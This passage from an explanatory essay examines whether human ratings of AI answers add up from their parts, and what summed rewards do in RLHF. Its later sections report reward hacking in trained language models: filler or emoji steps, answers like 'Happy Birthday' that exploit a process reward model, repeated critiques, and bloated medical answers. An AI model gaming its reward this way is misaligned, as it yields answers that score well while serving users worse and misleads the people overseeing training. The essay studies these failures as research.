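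Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. Errors in the automatic fact-checking may partly explain this, but Hosking and colleagues used human annotators and found a similarly low weight for factual errors.

### Adding up translation errors

People who evaluate machine translation have used both kinds of rating for years. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark up to five errors in each passage and label how serious each one was. They deducted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, so a passage with one major and two minor errors lost 7 points. A passage too garbled to analyse lost 25. A separate group of professionals rated each of the same passages as a whole, from 0 to 6.

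The two methods ranked ten sets of English–German translations almost identically, with only sixth and seventh place swapped. They agreed much less about individual passages. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two methods order pairs of items, was about 0.5. Without ties, this would mean that the methods ordered about three in four pairs the same way.

The rankings agree better because each one averages over more than a thousand passages. Averaging cancels much of the raters' random error, but it may also hide cases where the errors in a passage do more or less damage together than their sum suggests. Either could lower the correlation for single passages, and the correlation alone can't show which did. The sum is reasonable for choosing the best translation system, but the single-passage correlation is more relevant to a reward model, which has to score individual responses.

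Separate groups rated the wholes and the parts, so a rater's impression could not carry over from one kind of rating to the other. Both groups were professionals, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. For the overall ranking, though, who did the rating mattered more than whether they rated the parts or the whole. When crowdworkers used the same 0-to-6 scale for Chinese–English translations, they ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. Professionals ranked the two human translations first and second with both methods.

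Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error by trying weights from 1 to 10 and keeping the one that best combined a stable ranking with an ability to tell systems apart. They didn't derive it from overall judgments, so a different weight might match the overall ratings of single passages more closely.

In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), the same annotators first marked minor and major errors in a passage, then gave it an overall score from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed a total from the marked errors, again with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. They compared both scores with expert translators' ratings of the same passages from an earlier evaluation.

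| Annotators | Correlation of overall score with expert ratings | Correlation of error total with expert ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| First group | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Second group | 0.250 | 0.236 |

In both groups, the annotators' overall scores predicted the expert ratings better than the annotators' sums did, though only slightly in the second group. This is surprising because the expert ratings were themselves weighted totals of marked errors.

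The likely reason is that annotators notice more errors than they mark. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time, but they gave the intact version a higher overall score 86% of the time. The first group also marked fewer than one error for every two passages, so a large share must have tied at zero. A scale from 0 to 100 can separate passages that have the same error count. The advantage of the overall score may therefore come from incomplete marking and a finer scale, without any interaction between the errors.

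Kocmi and colleagues also point out two ways in which an error total can misrepresent a passage even if annotators mark every error. One mistake may affect two separate words, so the annotator marks it twice. If a text and its translation both repeat themselves, a penalty of 10 points becomes 20, although the translation is no worse. Dividing by length would fix the second problem, but it would turn the sum into an average.

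Marking the errors first may also change the 0-to-100 score, much as rating each moment changed the overall pain ratings in Ariely's experiment. The method may still be a good compromise for developers, since it keeps information about the parts without requiring a formula to combine them.

### Liked and disliked passages

Chatbot answers need a similar test, and one recent dataset comes close to providing it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) had annotators compare pairs of answers from a small Llama model. They highlighted the stretches of text they liked or disliked in each answer, gave reasons, and then chose the better answer. The researchers used the highlights to guide rewrites of the answers and did not use them to predict the choices, so the study gives no evidence on whether the answer with fewer disliked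 stretches usually won.

A simple count of the marked stretches might not predict the choices very well. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked stretches per answer and only 0.5 liked ones, so the count would mostly reflect complaints. They gave a reason for each complaint but didn't say how serious it was, and they could easily prefer an answer with five clumsy phrases to one with a single dangerous mistake.

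The annotators also weren't asked to highlight everything they noticed. When several people marked the same answers, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly ever on the exact stretches of text. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that one person may agree with another's complaint but not have thought to mark it. An unmarked sentence is difficult to interpret because it might be neutral, or the annotator might have liked it and moved on.

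Highlighting the text and giving reasons took only 9% longer than choosing an answer alone, and training on the rewrites produced better models than training on the choices. This shows that feedback on parts can be useful, but not that judgments of the parts add up to a judgment of the whole. The language model saw all of an annotator's feedback when it rewrote an answer, and it could change the surrounding text to keep the answer coherent. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a half-edited answer might be worse than the original because its style or aims would be inconsistent. If so, the value of fixing one sentence depends on whether the others have been fixed too.

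### Answers whose sentences are all correct

Ratings of medical advice show a clearer mismatch between parts and whole. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 real patients' questions from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six other physicians judged whether the answers were correct, were relevant to the question, and communicated risks. They rated either a whole answer or up to six of its sentences, with the rest of the answer in view. Three physicians judged each answer.

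The researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per aspect for each answer. An answer counted as correct only if none of its rated sentences was incorrect. It counted as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if at least one sentence did so. These rules are sensible, but the researchers chose them in advance and didn't derive them from the overall ratings.

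The physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated sentences instead of whole answers, with kappa rising from 0.74 to about 0.9. They agreed less about relevance, with kappa falling from 0.71 to about 0.3. For risks, kappa was 0.24 for whole answers and either 0.43 or 0.27 for sentences, depending on how the researchers scored the ratings. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a medical claim without considering much else, whereas relevance depends on several sentences together. A missing warning isn't in any sentence, so a physician has to think about what the answer should have contained.

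The method also changed which answers came out best on correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Who wrote the answers | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers ranked last when rated as wholes but first when rated sentence by sentence. Almost all of their rated sentences passed, so no reasonable rule for combining the sentence ratings would give these answers the lowest score. The same six physicians gave both kinds of rating, so differences in expertise can't explain the reversal.

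Bologna and colleagues suspect that length misled the raters, who may have mistaken detail for correctness. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. If this halo effect explains the overall ratings, the sentence ratings are fairer. But the raters may also have marked short answers down for leaving out something the patient needed to know, in which case the overall ratings contain useful information that the sentence ratings miss. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, so we don't know which ratings a developer should use.

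The sentence ratings also took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Ratings of only three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six, and took about as long as rating the whole answer. This is useful for comparing average correctness, but a reward based on three sampled sentences would miss a dangerous claim in a sentence that wasn't sampled.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

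None of these studies had an independent standard of how good each response was. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tried to create one by having Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six aspects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. For some tasks, 51 lawyers chose the better of two answers, and for others they scored answers with a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria written by legal experts. Answers earned points for meeting the criteria and lost points for faults such as invented material.

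When lawyers compared two answers directly, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric totals ranked that answer higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring one answer with a rubric. When many lawyers' judgments were pooled to order the three quality levels, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics.

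The rubrics may have been too coarse. On a single criterion, answers from different quality levels got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results. A better rubric might do much better, so the result counts against these particular criteria more than against adding up criteria in general.

The answer with the higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, after replacing the lower-quality answer with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% of the time to 43.7%.

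Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. On those assumptions, half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points, is associated with length. Lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, the midpoint of the two results, if neither answer had a length advantage. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent answer's original 20.3-point advantage over chance.

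A win rate of 57.0% isn't much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments and length may have helped the rubrics too. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more of the issues that matter. The lawyers' overall choices are still the best available measure of their preferences, but it is less clear that they measure legal quality.

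Experience doesn't explain the advantage of direct comparison. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice had the smallest gap between the methods (55.7% against 50.6%), though there were only seven of them. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so halo effects between the methods aren't a concern, but the study also can't show whether a lawyer's rubric scores add up to that lawyer's overall judgment.

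The study also changed two things at once, because lawyers compared whole answers with each other but scored the parts one answer at a time. Comparing may be easier than scoring, whether people are judging wholes or parts. Hal Arkes and colleagues separated these factors in experiments published in 2010, in which people evaluated colleges and job applicants. Participants gave each option an overall rating, rated its characteristics one by one, and compared options in pairs. For a set of ten colleges, the combined ratings of the characteristics matched the paired comparisons better than the overall ratings did, but this advantage disappeared with sixty colleges. Participants still preferred giving overall ratings. These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the lawyers, because colleges described by a few separate facts are much easier to divide into parts than a legal memo.

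Splitting the judgment has mixed effects on AI judges as well. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's agreement with human raters of argumentative school essays was 0.44 for overall scores and between 0.36 and 0.50 for separate criteria. Adding context and examples raised its agreement on the criteria to between 0.47 and 0.55. Llama 3.1 agreed with people more on overall scores (0.58) than on any of the criteria (0.49 to 0.56). On the legal tasks, all eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested did better when they compared whole answers than when they used the rubrics. GPT-5.4 gave excellent answers more points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent answers had a slightly lower average total. In Jahan and colleagues' study,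 giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine features hardly changed its accuracy, although it still made a single choice between the answers.

### How the match depends on who rates the parts

| Study | Parts and aggregation rule | Who rated | Result | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | Five aspects of speech, equal-weight sum | Same listeners, overall choice first | Sum predicts 93% of choices in Japanese, 83% in Spanish | Halo |
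| Jahan and colleagues | Nine features of answers, weighted sum | People chose, software and AI scored the features | Sum predicts 68% of choices | Noisy preferences and feature scores |
| Freitag and colleagues | Translation errors, weighted sum | Separate groups of professionals | Nearly the same ranking of systems, but a tau of about 0.5 for passages | Random error in the ratings |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Translation errors, weighted sum | Same annotators, errors first | Overall score closer to expert ratings than the sum | Unmarked errors |
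| CH-Wang and colleagues | Liked and disliked stretches of text, no rule | Same annotators, highlights first | No test of whether highlights predict choices | Incomplete highlights |
| Bologna and colleagues | Sentences, one incorrect sentence fails the answer | Same physicians | Physicians' answers last as wholes, first by sentences | Length or omissions |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 to 26 legal criteria, points minus deductions | Same pool of lawyers, one method per task | Intended order recovered 67% of the time by comparison, 54% by rubric | Length, and comparing against scoring |

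The sum of the part scores matched overall judgments best when the same people gave both and chose the overall winner first, and less well when software or a separate group scored the parts. We would expect this if the halo effect makes judgments look more additive than they are, but the studies also differ in material, difficulty and measure of agreement, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The part ratings were most useful where a rater could judge each part on its own, as with a mistranslated word or a false medical claim. They were least reliable for relevance, and a missing warning is hard to record in them because the omission doesn't belong to any particular sentence. A developer could reasonably score correctness sentence by sentence and judge relevance and completeness from the whole answer.

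## Do people judge stretches of behaviour by summing rewards

The studies of texts could not check ratings of parts against known values, because nobody knows the exact value of a sentence. In a simple game, researchers can set the points for each move and teach them to the raters. The researchers can then test whether the raters prefer the stretch of play with the higher total, as the partial-return model assumes.

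### A delivery van and two models of preference

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. Other moves cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. Participants learned the rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Knox and colleagues dropped 93 of the 143 participants, who had failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, leaving 50 people and 1,812 choices.

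Under the partial-return model, only the money earned or lost during the clip matters. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the van's moves fell short of the best possible play. When every move has a predictable result, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

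Here r_t is the reward for move t, and V*(s) is the most the van could still earn from position s. A clip with only the best possible moves has zero regret. The regret model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with differences in regret instead of differences in total reward.

Suppose the van loses 1 point per move, gains 50 for arriving, and starts five moves from its destination. It can score at most 45. The table compares two clips that start from that position.

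| Clip | Sum of rewards | Most the van can still earn afterwards | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two moves towards the destination | −2 | 47 | 0 |
| Two moves away from it | −2 | 43 | 4 |

The sums are equal, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip about 98% of the time.

The regret model is also additive. The intermediate values of V* cancel, so a clip's regret is the sum of its moves' regrets, and in this game each move's regret depends only on the move and the van's position. If people follow the regret model, they care about where a move leads as well as what it earns, but they could still be adding up the values of separate moves.

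### What people chose

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model did, but neither predicted them very well. Guessing gives each choice a probability of 50%. The partial-return model gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 56% (converted from the paper's losses of 0.62 and 0.57). Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so both would probably do better on ordinary pairs.

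The evidence is clearer among pairs with the same difference in reward sums. People still tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's position, both among pairs whose sums differed by $1 and among pairs whose sums differed by $2. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, so people must have considered more than the sum of rewards.

Giving each of the three terms its own weight raised the typical probability to about 58%. With the weight on money earned during the clip set to 1, the value of the final position had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting position −0.53. These two weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both zero under the partial-return model. People therefore gave almost full weight to what the van could still earn, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was.

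The instructions described the goal as making as much money as possible, which may have encouraged people to think ahead. People given no goal might pay more attention to what happens during the clip.

### The rewards each model recovered

Knox and colleagues also used each model to work out the rewards from people's choices alone. They then calculated the best way to play for the recovered rewards and scored that play by the true ones, with 1 for perfect play and 0 for random moves. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced scores above 0.9. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model passed 0.9 more often. So in this small game, using the less accurate model of human judgment did little harm once there was enough data.

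When the researchers left out clips in which the game ended early, the partial-return model's score fell to −12.7, far below random play, while the regret model scored 0.999. This failure doesn't depend on how people judge. If both clips contain the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move changes both sums equally, so the learner can't determine from the choices whether a move costs money or earns it. If the learned reward for each move is positive, the best plan is to drive around forever and never deliver anything.

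### Teaching people a different rule

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's judgments fit the models. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's sum of rewards or its regret, without telling people to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate either the sum or the highest final score still possible, which ranks clips from the same starting point in the same order as regret. These participants practised with feedback and were then asked which clip scored higher on the measure they had learned. A third experiment repeated the training but collected the choices in a new game, set in space, with different rewards.

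In the simplest experiment, the groups differed only in the question they were asked. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage summing, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judging by regret.

The table shows how often people chose the clip that each rule favours, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to move towards that rule.

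| Change | People per group | Higher sum of rewards | Lower regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers had a large effect, both towards summing and towards regret. Training and wording moved people more towards summing than towards regret, partly because the control groups already agreed with the regret model fairly often. Training in regret had no effect in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out, and these participants reported more trouble focusing.

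The effect of the question on summing was statistically significant, but I would treat it cautiously. The tests counted the roughly 440 choices in each group as independent, although nine people made them all.

Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. Neither reworded question significantly moved people towards the rule it was meant to encourage. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider how things turned out, but it moved their choices towards the regret model, which does not account for luck.

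These results suggest that people don't apply the same rule under every procedure. They do seem to default to regret, since the regret model matched more choices than the sum of rewards in all four control groups in the table. The training experiments are weak evidence that people's preferences changed, because someone who is asked which clip has the higher score can calculate the answer without preferring that clip. When people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 to 7, those trained to sum averaged 4.2 and those trained in regret averaged 6.3. The question experiment is more informative about preferences because participants were taught no rule, and its largest change was about 10 percentage points.

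The wording of a developer's instructions therefore affects what the reward model learns. Training people to sum doesn't guarantee a better reward, though. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted the partial-return model to choices made in the original game, the rewards recovered from people trained to sum led to good play less often than those from untrained people. They attribute this to the same difficulty in telling whether a move costs or earns money.

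### Rewards that depend on what came before

The partial-return and regret models both value a move by the current situation, however the agent got there. Researchers call a reward non-Markovian if it also depends on earlier events that the current state doesn't record. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, represent those events with a hidden state h, a running summary that the model updates after every step:

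$$G=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

G is the overall score, R is the reward for a step, and δ is the rule for updating the summary. In one task, a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key, and the agent's position doesn't show whether it has. A model without a hidden state had a mean squared error of 7.8 in predicting the overall score. The model that performed best across the tasks, which had a hidden state, had an error of 0.39.

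Such a model could also reproduce the peak-end rule. The hidden state would have to record the most intense moment so far and the latest one, and each step's reward would be the change in the average of the two. Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule as a reason to want hidden states. But all their labels came from formulas, and they designed the tasks so that history mattered. Their experiments show that a model can learn this kind of dependence from overall scores, but they don't test whether human ratings contain it.

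Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use human judgments, though they supplied the judgments themselves. They compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each of twelve simulated robot tasks. Their model scores a clip as

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward r̂_t depends on everything up to step t and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip. Like the sentence-level reward model with learned weights, it can represent configural judgments.

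The table shows how well robots performed when trained on rewards from each model. The last column gives the result for the benchmark's own reward.

| Tasks | Equal weights, no history | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walking through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
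| Handling objects | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains with human labels were large in the maze and small for handling objects. They don't show how much the unequal weights helped, because the three models also used different kinds of neural network. The Preference Transformer also performed well on simulated labels, which were made by summing the benchmark's rewards and so contained no human departure from summing. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history makes the model's rewards easier for the robot to learn from.

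On some of the easier tasks, the two equal-weight models did better with simulated labels than with human ones. This suggests that the human judgments weren't sums of the benchmark's rewards, but they could still have been sums of something else. For example, Kim and colleagues considered which way the robot in the maze was facing, but the simulated labels didn't reflect this.

A double backflip gives a clearer reason to include history. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to train a one-legged robot to flip twice in each jump. The robot didn't learn to do this when they used a model without history. Its position and speed don't show whether it is on its first or second rotation, so a reward based on them can't favour exactly two. Adding the missing rotation count to the state might be enough to solve this.

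Kim and colleagues also found that the weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards its goal or fell over. But they trained the robots on r̂_t without the weights. The robots therefore maximized an unweighted sum of rewards, although the model had been fitted to human choices using a weighted sum. Yin and colleagues' work on text has a similar mismatch between averaging and summing.

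### Complete answers and unfinished work

Most comparisons of chatbot answers can't distinguish the partial-return model from the regret model. Both answers start from the same prompt, so V*(s_start) cancels. Neither answer continues after its last token, so V*(s_end) is zero, and each token is added to the text deterministically. The difference in regret is therefore the difference in total reward with the sign reversed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training treats an answer as a single decision, which also removes the difference between the two preference models.

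The van experiments are therefore poor evidence about how people judge a finished answer. The moves also had fixed dollar values that people had just learned, whereas the value of a sentence may depend on the sentences around it.

The results probably carry over better to work that a rater sees before it is finished, such as part of a conversation or the first hour of an agent's work on a software problem. Suppose one agent has spent that hour tracing the cause of a bug without fixing anything, while another has hidden the symptom with a patch that someone will have to remove. If reward is given for visible results, the partial-return model predicts that raters will prefer the second agent, while the regret model may predict that they will prefer the first. A step reward learned from such comparisons would partly reflect what the step makes possible later, so it would be wrong to treat it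 as the value of the step's immediate result.

Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model assumes people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. An experienced programmer might see that the first agent is close to a solution. Someone with less experience might see only that the second agent has stopped the error message, and so prefer it.

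## What a learner gets wrong when it fits a sum to a whole judgment

In the van game, assuming the wrong rule about people's judgments usually did little harm once the learner had enough choices to learn from. So even if people don't judge by adding, it doesn't follow that adding up rewards will spoil a trained model. That conclusion takes a longer argument:

1. People's overall judgments of responses are not sums of context-free part values.
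2. The learner's reward is such a sum.
3. The gap between the two is systematic, so it doesn't average out like random noise.
4. Training moves the model towards responses for which the sum is too high.
5. The trained model therefore produces responses that people approve of less than its reward suggests.

Each step is open to dispute, and the argument holds for some training methods and not for others.

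### Which judgments and which rewards

The best reason to doubt that non-additivity matters is that sums often predict overall judgments very well, as they did for the Japanese listeners. But sums can still be badly wrong about unusual responses. A more serious weakness in the case against additivity is that the clearest evidence comes from studies of adjectives and pain, not chatbot answers.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) says that summing also assumes raters accurately add up their judgments of the parts, and that people probably don't do this when they watch a video.

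The argument applies mainly to rubrics that add up criteria and to process reward models whose step scores are summed. Its claim about the learner's reward is false for ordinary reward models and for DPO, which can match any scoring of whole responses. A process reward model's step scores can depend on context, since the model reads the earlier steps. But they usually fall within a narrow range, so a fatal mistake can lower the total by only a limited amount.

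### A sum that fits well until training begins

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the right advice is to go to an emergency department. A rater gives a score of 1 to any answer that leaves this advice out. An answer that includes it gets 5, plus 1 for each useful tip about home care. The training answers contain zero to four tips, and each number of tips appears equally often with and without the emergency advice.

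The best-fitting sum gives 6 points for the emergency advice and half a point for each tip. A tip is worth 1 point in a good answer and nothing in a dangerous one, but a sum has to use one value for both.

| Answer | Rater's score | Fitted sum |
|---|---:|---:|
| No emergency advice, no tips | 1 | 0 |
| No emergency advice, 4 tips | 1 | 2 |
| Emergency advice, no tips | 5 | 6 |
| Emergency advice, 4 tips | 9 | 8 |
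| No emergency advice, 14 tips | 1 | 7 |

The first four rows fall within the range the learner was trained on. In that range, the sum accounts for 95% of the variation in the ratings and never ranks an answer without the emergency advice above one with it. A developer who tested it on similar answers would find almost nothing wrong. The last row lies outside that range, and its tips more than offset the missing advice. In the earlier table of four responses, three excellent parts offset a fatal one in the same way.

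Disagreement between raters may well be larger than this misfit. But that noise pushes the learned values up or down at random, so more data reduces its effect. The misfit would remain, because more data would only bring the learner's estimate of a tip's value closer to half a point.

A model that could recognize the emergency would score higher by giving both the advice and the tips. A model is therefore most likely to substitute other good parts for a critical part when the critical part is hard to get right and the others are easy.

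The example also depends on training reaching answers with 14 tips. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model could keep the trained model in the range where the sum fits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how training can go wrong when such restraint is too weak. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and regularly had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 training steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

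This result supports only the more general claim that long training exposes errors in a reward, whatever their source. It isn't evidence against using a weighted sum, because both judges' verdicts went into the same one.

### Filler that raises the total

Suppose a process reward model scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the last step contains a mistake. The total is 2.8. Adding four steps that restate the question, each scored 0.9, raises the total to 6.4 without fixing the mistake.

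In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. A reward for correct final answers raised its accuracy on the MATH test from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the sum of the scores for each step of a solution to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems. The model had learned to write many very short steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the pointless steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but because every positive score raises the sum, the total reward reached 146.

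Gao and colleagues then limited the total in two ways. They subtracted a threshold from each step's score and capped the result at zero, so good steps added nothing and bad ones lowered the total. They also subtracted the next step's score from each step's score, so most of the scores cancel in the sum. With both changes, the step scores no longer did harm, but accuracy reached only 31.4%, less than one percentage point higher than with rewards for correct answers alone.

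Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the filler in the four-step example also raises the average, from 0.7 to 0.8. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into needless sub-steps to increase the share of correct steps. Another reward in the same paper divided by the number of steps, and models trained on it put the whole solution into a single step, which got a perfect score if the judge accepted it.

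The same thing happens outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and at first rewarded it for the share of human critics' points it covered. The model wrote far too many critiques. Also penalizing surplus critiques worked for longer, but the model eventually began repeating identical ones. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final verdict fell.

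*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found a similar pattern of repetitive text, rising reward and falling accuracy with two kinds of step score. Rewards tied closely to the final outcome were less prone to it. This makes sense, because a repeated step doesn't make a correct answer more likely.

### Endings and orderings

A context-free reward also gives a good closing passage the same credit wherever it appears. Suppose a short, reassuring summary adds 2 points to a rating when it comes last and nothing anywhere else. If it comes last in three-quarters of the training answers that contain it, the learner will assign it about 1.5 points in any position. A model that writes the summary five times then earns about 7.5 points, although the rater would add at most 2.

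A reward model that takes the text so far as input could learn to penalize repetition, but it still couldn't identify which sentence would be the last.

A sum also leaves out the order of a response's parts, which can affect the judgment. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), people judging whether an agent behaved respectfully often considered the order of its actions, such as whether it picked up garbage before collecting an apple. Suppose a rater gives 8 when the garbage comes first and 5 when the apple does. A learner that gives each action one fixed value must predict the same score for both orders. Its best compromise is 6.5, which is off by 1.5 points each time.

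Training on comparisons doesn't help a sum of fixed values capture the effect of order. If two versions of a response have the same parts and people prefer the one with the garbage first 90% of the time, the sum still predicts 50%, whatever the values are. The average Bradley–Terry loss on these comparisons then stays at 0.69, while a model that accounted for order could reach 0.33.

With text, the learner may reduce the penalty by crediting something else that differs between the answers. If well-ordered explanations tend to contain words such as "first" and "therefore", the learner could assign the value of good order to those words. A language model could then get that credit by adding the words to a badly ordered explanation.

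### Planning without solving

*Stop Summation* compared summing step scores with taking their minimum. The researchers trained a process reward model on human labels of whether each step in a solution was correct, then used its scores to train three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. *Stop Summation* gives a real example, an attempt with three planning steps followed by six steps of a faulty solution. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps, including the correct ones, received negative credit. Training on this attempt makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Stopping after the plan would have given a higher total, 2.71 instead of 2.54.

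When credit depended mainly on the lowest step score, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most. This is closer to how a teacher would treat a solution with a mistake.

With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the model's average score on five sets of competition problems had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The table shows the results with the minimum. The last column shows the results when training also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

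| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Minimum step score | Minimum plus some correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

These scores come from the best point in each training run. When the researchers used the minimum without any reward for correct answers, reward hacking still began at about step 270. The model wrote nothing, or something irrelevant such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The process reward model scored such text highly because it processes text from left to right, so its score couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. Taking the minimum can't fix this because these answers contain no solution steps that could score badly.

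In another failure, the model put its whole solution into one step, because the researchers had calculated the average they subtracted from each score in a way that penalized solutions with more steps.

The experiment shows that an unlimited sum can badly damage training, but it doesn't show exactly why the minimum worked better. A minimum stops good steps from making up for bad ones, and it also stops the total from growing with the solution's length. Gao and colleagues also got stable training by keeping a sum but limiting its size. Both experiments measured success by correct answers, so neither shows whether people judge solutions by their worst step.

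### Changing only the aggregation rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the cleanest test because it kept the criteria and the training algorithm the same and changed how the criteria were combined. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with an AI judge checking the criteria, and then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

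| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers or changing the weights hardly helped. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

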